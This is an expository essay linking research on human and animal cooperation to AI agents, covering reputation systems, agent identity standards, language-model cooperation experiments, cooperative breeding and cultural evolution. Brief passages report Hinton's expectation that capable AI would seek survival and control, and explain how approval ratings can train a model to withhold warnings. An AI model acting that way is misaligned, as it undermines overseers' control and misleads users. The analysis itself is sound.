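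Friedman and Resnick modeled how cooperation changes when people can freely take new names. A large population plays a donation game, in which a player can give up c = 1 to give their partner b = 2. Players get random partners each round and can see everything done under each name. In each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and punish only those who recently misbehaved, and nearly everyone cooperates. If players can change names at will, they can defect and then be trusted again as newcomers. Players could prevent this if they all defected forever once anyone defected, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everybody.

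A more robust solution is to make newcomers pay dues. They cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them, so an established name becomes worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players make occasional mistakes and α is below 0.3, no equilibrium does noticeably better than this one. It loses a fraction

α/(2 − α)

of the payoff from full cooperation. If players stay for ten rounds on average, the loss is about 5 per cent, and established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. If players stay for only four rounds, the loss rises to 14 per cent and the rate of exploitation to 76 per cent. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a small burden among long-lived agents but a large one among agents that an operator creates for a single job.

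Charging for new names would let players trust newcomers, but no single fee suits everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times more to the poor than to the rich. One defection gains 1 point, so a fee high enough to deter the rich from defecting would be equivalent to a loss of over 100 points for the poor. The poor can expect to earn only about 10 points in total, so they would stay away.

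Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent name per community. An intermediary checks that nobody gets two, and players distrust anyone without such a name. The intermediary can certify a name without seeing it by using a blind signature, a cryptographic technique similar to signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. This lets people be accountable without revealing who they are.

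### Who or what has the reputation

Giving each person a permanent name works for tracking reputation because people cannot be copied. This is less reliable for AI agents, because an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent, erase their memories, or replace the model while keeping the name.

Copies that share a name face a social dilemma among themselves. Suppose n copies take turns at random using one name, and partners always know what the last copy did. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, a copy that refuses to help saves 1 point. Whichever copy uses the name next loses 3 points, worth 2.7 now, but the chance that it is the same copy is only 1 in n. The refusing copy's expected loss is therefore 1.35 with two copies, so it does better by helping, but only 0.9 with three, so it does better by refusing. If the copies share a reward, each has reason to protect the name however many there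 are.

An agent with no memory between sessions can still have a reputation, because others can remember how it behaved. But it cannot recall who cheated it, and it may not know its own standing, which some of the leading-eight strategies take into account. A shared register could supply both pieces of information at the start of each session. If the agent is retrained, however, its old record describes a model that no longer exists.

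A reputation could belong to any of four things.

| Bearer | What the record tells a partner | How to escape a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | How the model tends to behave for many different users | The developer releases a new version |
| The running instance | How this copy has behaved with its present instructions and memory | The operator ends the session and starts another |
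| The account | How agents using this name have behaved, even if the model has changed | The owner opens a new account |
| The operator | How a person or company runs its agents | The owner sets up another company |

A reputation helps partners predict an AI agent's behaviour and gives someone a reason to make it behave well. The agent's weights and current instructions matter most for prediction. To deter bad behaviour, the reputation should attach to whoever can change the agent's behaviour and loses business when partners refuse to deal with the agent, usually the operator. A useful record would therefore identify both the operator and the model version, so that partners can give less weight to evidence about older versions.

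In training, the reputation has to belong to the learner itself. The learner must keep the same name throughout an episode, and the episode must be long enough for other agents' refusals to cooperate to reduce its reward. If records are cleared at the start of every episode, the learner escapes its past reputation each time, as if it had taken a new name.

### Agent identifiers in late 2026

Most identifiers for AI agents establish who is behind an agent without recording how it has behaved. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification that ties an agent's name to an internet domain and lets others check the link using certificates and a public log. The name includes a version number, which would reveal an update if the operator changes it. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, took in the Agent Name Service on 10 November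 with support from 11 organisations, but the specifications are still drafts.

Several rival proposals also build on domain names, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out that the domain industry has a commercial interest in such proposals. A domain name is cheap, so it works like a very low entry fee. Anyone who can gain more than the price of a name by cheating can afford to buy another.

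A company's legal identity is harder to replace. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a proposal from GLEIF, the foundation behind the legal entity identifiers that companies use in financial transactions. The proposal would let others verify which organisation sent an agent, what the agent may do and for how long. Any reputation the agent acquired would then attach to its operator.

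*ERC-8004*, a standard for registers on the public blockchain Ethereum, adds reputation. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. One register lists agents, another holds feedback from their clients, and a third records independent checks of their work, for example by someone who has run the same job again.

Client feedback has weaknesses also found in online marketplaces. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because users feared getting one in return. If new names are easy to get, an operator can also create fake clients who leave positive feedback.

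Under *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation and exploit it. But Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which players who would usually be tempted to defect before leaving keep cooperating because they can sell their good names.

US agencies have not settled on a system for identifying AI agents. NIST, the national standards institute, has made agent identity a research aim, and its February 2026 concept paper on the subject drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified way of identifying AI agents across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

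### Reputation against contracts and mediation

Reliable names and records help only if agents use them well. *CoopEval* tested this by giving language models four kinds of support for cooperation in the same games. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each had instructions to maximise its own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

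The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game with a common pot. They also played a trust game, in which one player decided whether to invest more with another, who could share the proceeds or keep them, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers chose prices and each gained by slightly undercutting the other. Without support for cooperation, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first, and only GPT-4o often cooperated.

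In the repetition condition, players kept the same partner. In the reputation condition, they got a new partner every round and saw a record of that partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had acted, and how those players' own partners had acted. Both conditions had an 80 per cent chance of another round.

Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegated, and defect for a player who delegated alone. A player then never does worse by delegating than by defecting directly.

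Contracts changed the payoffs. In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

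*CoopEval* scaled the results so that 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. It also simulated selection, in which models that earned more made up a growing share of the population.

| Support | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not available |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not available |
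| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four kinds of support can sustain full cooperation. The proof is weaker when players see only a partner's own record, because the threat to punish a defector may not be credible. Image scoring has the same flaw. A fuller record should help because it lets players distinguish a justified refusal from an unprovoked one, but the models did worse with it than with the partner's record alone. About two thirds of the difference came from the trust game.

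Reputation seems to have lagged partly because models struggled to interpret the records. Under reputation, 58 per cent of their written justifications mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other support. With a reputation, a player has to work out what past moves mean for the next one, whereas a contract states the new payoffs and a mediator requires the player only to decide whether to delegate.

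The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Friedman and Resnick's solution works only if a good record earns better treatment than a blank one. Otherwise, an agent gains by discarding its identity even when its record is good. However, only the first round had partners without records, so some of the difference may reflect growing distrust as defections accumulated.

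The models also failed to respond properly to the incentive to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler record, their score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent. Cooperation should have risen, because a good reputation is worth more when there are more rounds in which to use it.

Reputation worked much better when the players had no temptation to defect. In a stag hunt that *CoopEval* ran as a check, the models averaged 4.96 points out of 5 with the simpler reputation record, compared with 4.79 under repetition, 4.71 under mediation, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with none of these mechanisms. A player in this game only needs to know whether the partner will cooperate, and past behaviour is good evidence of that.

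The comparison was also somewhat unfair to reputation. Tewolde, one of the researchers, notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that players could vote on contracts and mediators but had no way to agree on a norm for judging records. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, which reputation does not. These models made poor use of raw histories, but they might do better with a simple good-or-bad label based on one of the leading-eight norms.

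### Agents that learn how to judge each other

A developer can supply the norm and reward agents for having a good reputation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, did this with 40,000 simulated agents, each playing with four neighbours. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation score and defecting lowered it, and the score counted towards the agent's reward. When it counted heavily, nearly all the agents cooperated, largely because a good reputation was itself rewarded. The result is not evidence of indirect reciprocity, because the agents did not consult a partner's reputation when choosing whether to cooperate.

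Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents work out for themselves what a reputation should mean. In their method, COOPER, each agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1, starting at 0, without being told that a high score is good. One part of the agent's network combines its scores with those of its neighbours, which amounts to gossip. Another part revises a partner's score after they play, based on their last two meetings. The agent then chooses its moves using its partner's score and an estimate of its own reputation.

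All these parts learn from the rewards of the game. The only thing that shapes the scores directly is a penalty for differing from the neighbours' average. This penalty helps the agents converge on a common norm, but it also means that the norm does not come from game rewards alone.

Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among agents that defected against anyone with a score of 0.5 or less. Each act of cooperation raised an agent's score by 0.25, so the COOPER agent had to cooperate several times before the others would cooperate with it. It learned to do so, and its good reports about agents that cooperated in return led those agents to cooperate with each other too.

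In a mixed group, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with partners that helped unconditionally than with those whose help depended on its reputation. It apparently cooperated to earn a reputation that would get it help, not out of general kindness. It did not fully exploit the unconditional helpers, probably because doing so would have hurt its reputation with other partners.

The team then trained groups of ten COOPER agents from scratch in a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. The agents learned to cooperate on all three kinds of network tested, and cooperated most where a few agents had many connections. Agents trained without reputations ended up defecting, even in an easier game with c = 0.1. In a more complex game, where agents moved around a grid collecting coins, COOPER improved cooperation only moderately.

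When everyone was connected, the agents learned norms under which they tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate after defection. The leading eight norms generally produce the opposite behaviour. Some of Kasberger and colleagues' learners also cooperated only after mutual defection. An agent trained in such a group could badly misread a person who expects one favour to lead to another.

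When Song and colleagues removed gossip from COOPER, cooperation fell sharply. When they removed the part that learns from direct experience, cooperation never developed, because the agents were passing on opinions that none of them had checked against behaviour. But direct reciprocity may explain some of COOPER's success. If all ten agents play in each of an episode's 50 rounds, any two meet five or six times, and the agents keep track of their recent meetings with each partner.

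The experiment also made reputations easier to track than they would be among agents on the internet. No agent could change its name or share one with copies, and agents passed on their true opinions automatically. A harder test would let agents lie in their gossip and buy new names, and would vary the price of a name to see when cooperation breaks down.

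## Dependent young and shared childcare

A newborn cannot return a favour and has no reputation to protect, but someone has to feed it. Among the other living apes, the mother almost always does this. Human children also depend on fathers, grandparents and others in the group, who provide about half of childcare after early infancy, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017).

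Biologists call a species a cooperative breeder if others help the parents raise their young. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that our ancestors became cooperative breeders and that this made them unusually cooperative in general. Kristen Hawkes, one of the critics of the stag-hunt account, developed the argument further. Human children stop nursing at about three, a year or two earlier than other apes, but adults have to provide for them well into adolescence. A mother can therefore have another baby before her older children can feed themselves, but only if somebody helps her.

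### Helpful carers and persuasive infants

Shared childcare puts different pressures on carers and infants. Some carers are relatives, such as grandmothers. A grandmother's relatedness to her grandchild is one quarter, so by Hamilton's rule natural selection favours her helping if the child gains more than four times what she gives up. A hungry toddler could easily gain that much from food an adult can spare. Kinship cannot explain all human childcare, though, because many helpers are unrelated to the child.

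This pressure favours carers who notice a need and act on it without being asked. Marmosets, small South American monkeys that breed cooperatively, do this routinely. They carry other parents' infants, and an adult with food will often call the young over and wait for them to take it. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive marmosets may share up to 80 per cent of the food they obtain in food-sharing tests.

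Human infants have a different problem because their mothers hand them to other adults, who may be busy or unwilling, and they compete with other children for those adults' attention. Hrdy and Hawkes argue that these conditions favoured infants who could read adults' moods and win them over. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera list behaviours that could have served this purpose, none of which apes show with each other. Babies smile at people from a distance at about six weeks, take turns exchanging sounds and expressions from about two months, and by their first birthday point at things just to share their interest in them.

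An infant can be very good at winning care without being inclined to give it. It could even benefit from exaggerating its needs at its siblings' expense. Helping is one way to win adults over, so winning care and giving it can develop together, but selection for one does not guarantee the other.

### Which primates feed others unprompted

The main evidence is about carers. For *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), Burkart, Allon and colleagues gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species. They placed food on a board outside the cage. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the others, but it couldn't get any for itself, because the food was too far from the handle and the board slid back when the animal let go.

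Each group had five test sessions with 70 of these trials each. In five control sessions the bowl was empty, which showed whether animals pulled the handle just for fun. The score came from the last two test sessions, when the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling earned them nothing. It was the percentage of trials in which one animal provided food for another, counting only providers that pulled significantly more often when there was food.

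Lion tamarins, close relatives of marmosets, provided food in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last session. Ruffed lemurs and lion-tailed macaques provided none in their last two sessions. The researchers compared possible explanations using a statistical score based on how closely each one fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. The table shows how far each explanation fell behind the best one. A gap of more than 10 usually means an explanation has very little support compared with the best one.

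| Explanation | Gap, without humans | Gap, with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Care of infants by others | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance around food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Humans were 0.85 standard deviations from the line that Burkart and colleagues fitted to the other species, so they were not outliers. However, the human data came from 21 kindergarten children in Zurich, who had presumably been taught to share.

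The poor result for cooperative hunting is only weak evidence against the interdependence hypothesis, which holds that early humans could not get enough food without partners. Only two of the non-human species, chimpanzees and capuchins, hunted cooperatively, and neither depends on joint hunting to survive.

### Criticism of the primate evidence

The large differences in the table rest on little data. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021) points out that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group, and asks whether testing several groups of each would have changed the result. One unusually generous or quarrelsome group could misrepresent its species.

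*Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie* raises another criticism, that the hypothesis should also hold outside primates. It adds that all the cooperative breeders in the sample except humans belonged to one family of monkeys. They may have inherited both shared care and generosity from a common ancestor, which makes them closer to one example than to several. Burkart and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry, but this doesn't increase the number of independent cases.

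Results from other tests are mixed. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* cites tests in which cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, both cooperative breeders, showed no tendency to help. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, however, found no giving in the same kind of group test, as the hypothesis predicts, since bonobo mothers raise their young alone. Great apes do sometimes help when another animal signals a need, but the hypothesis is about unprompted giving and does not explain that kind of help.

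Helpers also have their own interests. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart, 2015), a study of 49 marmosets, found that groups with more female helpers were less generous and less tolerant. Females sometimes compete fiercely to become the group's breeder, so another female's infants may be rivals as well as relatives.

The hypothesis also depends on when shared care began. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue that it began before our ancestors' brains grew large. Big brains take a long time to mature, and without help mothers would have had too few children to sustain the population. A rival idea is that natural selection favoured earlier birth because it gave infants' brains more to learn from. Burkart and colleagues reply that children born prematurely tend to have lower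 test scores later, even after researchers adjust for illness and family background. But babies could have evolved to cope with slightly earlier birth and still be harmed by birth months too soon. No fossil shows who cared for infants, so the order of events is an inference.

### Wild and captive marmosets

If carers are tolerant because infants need them, they should be more tolerant where infants are harder to raise. de Oliveira Terceiro, Arruda and colleagues (2021), in *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets*, compared 25 wild marmosets in Brazil with 23 captive ones in Switzerland. Wild marmosets have to carry infants over long distances, protect them from predators and find food for them.

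In 133 sessions, researchers put out a one-metre-square tray with one piece of banana for each marmoset, not counting infants. Wild marmosets shared food and ate side by side more than captive ones did. They also spent more time on the tray and ran off with food less often, except for the breeding females. By contrast, lemurs, chimpanzees and orangutans, whose mothers get much less help raising their young, are more tolerant in captivity than in the wild, probably because there is plenty to eat.

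The evidence is still thin, coming from only two wild groups and four captive ones. In the main statistical models, living in the wild had a significant effect only in combination with an animal's sex or breeding status. The overall difference between wild and captive animals appeared in follow-up comparisons. The settings also differed in food supply, predators and group composition, any of which could have affected tolerance. Kinship is an unlikely explanation, because the captive animals were more closely related but less tolerant.

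Infant care may not be the explanation either, because whether a group had infants at the time did not help predict its tolerance. The researchers suggest that growing up in a group whose members need each other more could make marmosets more tolerant as adults. That would fit this finding, but they did not test it.

### Combining childcare and foraging

Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera concede that the 2012 reply to Hawkes about early-developing skills was inadequate, because children show these skills many years before they have to forage. They also think the childcare account cannot explain norms, institutions or a full language, because children don't need these to get an adult's attention.

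Their proposal combines the two. Infants who were good at sharing attention with adults got more care, and as they grew up the same skills helped them hunt and gather with others. Skills that benefited adult foragers also began to appear earlier in childhood, when they were useful for practice. Mothers who had help with children could forage more, and the helpers shared what they brought back.

Older children have to get along with both adults and other children. Adults have more power and knowledge, so a child does well by pleasing them. Other children are roughly equals, who may exploit a child who is too timid and shun one who is too domineering. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera think children learn to cooperate as equals mostly from each other. If they are right, training an AI system only to please the people in charge would leave out an important part of human childhood.

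The evidence for the combined account is indirect. As the account predicts, infants share attention and point more readily with adults than with other infants, but this may be because adults are more likely to respond. The account is also hard to refute, because it allows influences in both directions and so can fit almost any age at which a skill appears.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, although he said it was unclear how. Egan reports his argument in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton expects capable AI systems to try to stay alive and gain control, whatever their other goals, and thinks people will fail to dominate systems much smarter than themselves. The only case he knows of in which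 a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

Hinton told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), that an AI mother able to rewrite its own code would not remove its concern for people, just as most human mothers would refuse to switch off their concern for their children. If one AI mother did turn on people, he said, others would have to restrain it. Hinton was still arguing for maternal instincts in AI at a New York summit in 2026, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

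The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li replied in 2025 that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear of Softmax preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling values. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that at the same conference a year later, Li called AI "a tool" and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, objected to the story that it is becoming a separate species. If they are right, AI may have no self-interest for maternal instincts to restrain.

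Hinton's analogy has a gap even if AI does develop interests of its own. A baby can influence its mother because natural selection favored mothers who respond to the children carrying their genes. People and AI systems have no such genetic tie, so developers would have to create both the instinct and whatever maintains it. Hinton acknowledges that the maternal instinct took a huge amount of evolution to produce. The argument about rewriting code is more persuasive, since an agent that cares about people has a reason to keep caring. But it applies only once the agent cares, and a developer could still retrain the system.

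Hinton also describes a mother's care as unconditional. But Burkart and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that mothers in cooperatively breeding species, including humans, tend to adjust their care to how much help they expect. An AI modeled on real mothers might therefore care less when it expected less help.

Li's concern about agency is hard to dismiss because a caring mother also overrules her baby. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the related worry that AI could spoil people and make them passive. It holds that caregiving should produce someone able to care for others in turn. Human parents usually expect their children to grow up, but people would remain in the baby's position under Hinton's proposal.

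*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) instead treats humans as parents who gradually grant AI more autonomy. This would give AI a childhood, but people would still need a reason to expect the AI to look after them once it had grown up.

### Simulations with dependent young

Few simulations require agents to raise dependent young, and the clearest example covers only feeding by parents. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) put up to 2,500 agents in a grid world with plants to eat. Each agent had a small neural network that stayed fixed for life. An agent with enough energy could reproduce, and its offspring inherited the network with small random changes. Agents received no reward for feeding others.

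The researchers made life harder for infants by having them move more slowly, more often fail to eat, or get less energy from food. When being fed by another agent increased an infant's expected lifespan more, more feeding evolved and agents directed it more at their own young. This increase in lifespan explained about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of feeding across runs, so chance and other factors also mattered a lot.

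The relationship weakened considerably when offspring appeared at random places instead of next to their parents, and less when agents could no longer recognise their own young. Parents thus fed their offspring partly because the offspring were nearby, which is another example of assortment. However, each infant was nearly a copy of its only parent, with a relatedness close to 1. The simulation therefore tests ordinary parental care under very favourable conditions, and cannot show whether grandmothers or unrelated adults would help.

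*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) includes dependent young in a world of language-model agents. Offspring start out weak and usually need food from their parents to survive. Agents receive information about who their parents and offspring are. They also have assigned moral types, so their concern for others does not have to arise from childcare.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) treats the AI as the child. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network to bring people water when they ask, even when the child could earn more by doing its own task. The mother blocks harmful actions and teaches the child to grade actions by their effects on the person. After the mother leaves, the child may choose only actions with a grade of at least one half, or the highest-graded action if none qualifies.

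Balogh proves that this protection holds however large the child's own reward becomes, provided that its model of the world is correct and later learning cannot change the judgements. Multiplying rewards by the grades would not give this protection. Suppose helping earns 3 and has a grade of 1, while ignoring a thirsty person has a grade of 0.2. A child that considers only the current step will ignore the person once its own task earns more than 15.

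The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But Balogh defined harm in advance and protected the rule that forbids it. The result shows how to preserve a constraint in a small, fully specified world, but not that raising or being raised produces care. Balogh also proves that relabelling which outcomes are harmful doesn't change what a learner learns if neither its reward nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person. Any concern for others in such a learner would have to come from another source.

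### Whether current training resembles the carer or the infant

A developer could try to supply that concern by letting young agents repay their carers. Suppose feeding a young agent takes 1 point per round for T rounds, after which it gives its carer 3 points in every round. For a carer with a discount factor of γ, raising it pays when

γᵀ > 1/4.

γ must exceed 0.87 if the young agent needs 10 rounds to grow up, and 0.93 if it needs 20. Slow growth therefore makes care harder to sustain among self-interested learners. It favours helpful carers only if they already have a stake in the young, through kinship or a reward that depends on the young agent's welfare. With several carers, each would also have an incentive to leave the feeding to the others.

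Developers adjust most language models towards answers that people rate highly. This puts a model in much the same position as Hrdy's infant, since both succeed by learning what people want and winning their approval. The resemblance is weaker for programming tasks, where a computer checks the answer and success does not depend on a person's approval.

Suppose a user asks a model to polish a business plan that contains a ruinous mistake. If users rate the polished plan 9 out of 10, but only 7 when the model points out the mistake, training on those ratings teaches the model not to mention it. A reward based on how the business did a year later would favour the warning. Ratings can also teach a model to warn people, but only if the raters notice the mistake and value hearing about it.

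AI systems also resemble infants in depending on others, since they need people to run and repair them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of AI systems that compete to reproduce. If people respond to failures by preferentially restoring the systems that benefit them, selection can favour those systems even when being helpful slows their reproduction in normal times. This advantage can disappear once AI systems no longer need people to restore them, much as an infant's reason to please its carers weakens as it grows up.

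To train a carer, a developer would have to reward an agent for how the young agents in its care fare later, including those that never asked for help. Some young agents should fail to signal real needs, and others should signal needs they do not have. Otherwise, an agent that responds only to signals would score as well as one that responds to real needs. The reward should also depend on how well the young agents manage alone, because a carer rewarded only for their comfort could do best by preventing them from growing up.

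## Generational turnover and the passing on of norms

Children eventually replace the adults who raised them. This turnover lets selection act, because a trait becomes more common only if its carriers leave more successors than others. It also means each generation must learn the group's norms afresh, so a norm lasts only if newcomers pick it up. Finally, turnover ends any one individual's influence, whether that person is a feared bully or a generous leader who keeps the peace.

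A developer can reproduce the learning and selection effects of turnover separately. If agents leave at random, newcomers have to learn from those that remain, but there is no selection. If the developer fills the empty places with copies of the best agent's weights, there is selection, but the new agents have nothing to learn.

### What newcomers learn

New arrivals tend to weaken cooperation at first. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* found that newcomers to groups in a multiplayer online game contributed considerably less than established members. The longer they stayed, the more they gave and the more closely they matched their group.

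Children can pick up local norms quickly. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, children in middle childhood inferred how kind or unkind people in a new setting were after only brief exposure to it. They then followed the local norm in a social dilemma, but only in that setting. Learning norms this easily would help a selfish group keep its customs as much as it helps a cooperative one.

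Teaching can also change a norm. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told people about an island where, for instance, purple berries are poisonous to creatures called Glerks. Each participant wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and the next generation of participants learned about the island only from these summaries. Over four generations, more participants wrote "don't eat the purple berries" without giving the reason. Across five such scenarios, agreement that the dangerous action was forbidden rose from 3.48 to 4.32 on a six-point scale, and agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Teachers' preference for short warnings and learners' tendency to take a warning for a rule were enough to produce this change without selection.

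### Copying the successful and copying the majority

Payoff-biased copying, in which people imitate whoever is doing well, usually undermines cooperation within a group. Defectors in the donation game earn more than cooperators in the same group, so a newcomer who imitates the top earners learns to defect. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, cites experiments in which people copied the highest earners, who were the most selfish, and cooperation often fell.

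Copying between groups can have the opposite effect. With b = 3 and c = 1, a group with 80 per cent cooperators averages 1.6 points per member, while one with 20 per cent averages 0.4. The poorer group would gain by adopting the richer group's most common behaviour, but not by copying its richest members, who defect.

Under conformist copying, people adopt the most common behaviour more often than its share of the population would suggest. Suppose each newcomer observes three randomly chosen adults and does what most of them do. If a share x of the adults cooperates, the share among newcomers is

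3x² − 2x³.

Starting from 60 per cent, cooperation reaches 97 per cent in five generations. Starting from 40 per cent, it falls to 3 per cent.

Conformity also preserves differences between groups despite migration. Suppose everyone in one group cooperates, nobody in another does, and the groups exchange a tenth of their members every generation. If the behaviour were purely genetic, the gap in cooperation rates would shrink by a fifth each generation, to about 11 percentage points after ten generations. If newcomers follow the majority of three adults, cooperation settles at about 94 per cent in the first group and 6 per cent in the second.

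### Cultural group selection and its critics

In Boyd and Richerson's theory of cultural group selection, chance leads groups to adopt different norms, and conformity or punishment maintains those differences. Groups with cooperative norms then grow faster, win wars, attract migrants or have their customs copied. Punishment can sustain almost any norm, even a harmful one, if being punished is worse than complying. Competition between groups is supposed to weed out the harmful norms.

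In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) tested the theory among four herding peoples in northern Kenya who compete for pasture and raid each other's livestock. They asked 759 people about their norms and whether characters in short stories should help or spare someone from another group.

Differences between ethnic groups accounted for 9 to 22 per cent of the variation in norms. The corresponding genetic figure was at most 0.2 per cent among 27 neighbouring groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In large groups, the share of variation that lies between groups roughly equals the r in Hamilton's rule. For general helpfulness within an ethnic group to spread genetically, the benefit would therefore have to be at least 500 times the cost, compared with about 5 to 12 times for it to spread culturally.

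As the theory predicts, people were less willing to endorse helping members of culturally different groups. When the share of cultural variation that lay between two groups rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the predicted rate of endorsement nearly halved. Geographic distance had no significant effect, but its correlation with cultural difference was 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. The Rendille were an exception, because they were more willing to help the Samburu, stronger neighbours whose friendship they need, than to help another Rendille clan. This looks more like a result of mutual dependence than of cultural similarity.

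Smith accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts the proposed mechanisms. Experiments seldom find conformity in cooperation problems, and people seem to punish selectively, in ways that bring them better treatment later. Smith prefers the explanation that people design institutions for their own benefit. In the 1970s, for example, the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was overfishing its waters. After a decade of trial and error, the villagers settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and exposed cheats quickly. They did not copy or compete with another village. Norms probably take 500 years or more to spread through conflict between groups, whereas foragers' cooperation can change within a generation.

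Cultural group selection and Smith's alternative both predict that groups with better rules will prosper when groups compete, but they differ on where those rules come from. A developer recreating cultural group selection would therefore need many separate populations that replace one another, while one following Smith's account would need agents that can recognise a bad rule and agree on a better one.

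### Ten generations of language-model agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether language models develop cooperative norms over generations. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

Each population consisted of 12 copies of one model, and each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in random pairs. One agent in each pair could donate any amount, and the other received double that amount. Agents alternated between donating and receiving. No two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity, and they did not know when the game would end. Donors could see what share of its resources the recipient had donated in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had donated in the round before, and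 so on, up to three steps back.

Vallinder and Hughes told each agent to finish with as many units as possible and had it write a strategy before playing. The six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents saw the survivors' strategies and scores, and modified those strategies to create their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Average final resources grew over the generations among Claude agents, changed little among Gemini agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. Claude's strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent opened by donating 40 per cent of its resources. A tenth-generation agent opened by donating 62 per cent, then based its donations on a weighted average of those it could see and gave less to anyone who had donated under 24 per cent. One tenth-generation GPT-4o agent opened by donating 6 per cent.

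Claude's success varied with the starting population. In the three runs where cooperation grew, first-generation agents donated 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average. In the other two, they donated 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population starting below some threshold will inevitably end up defecting. Conformist copying would produce such a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish that one exists.

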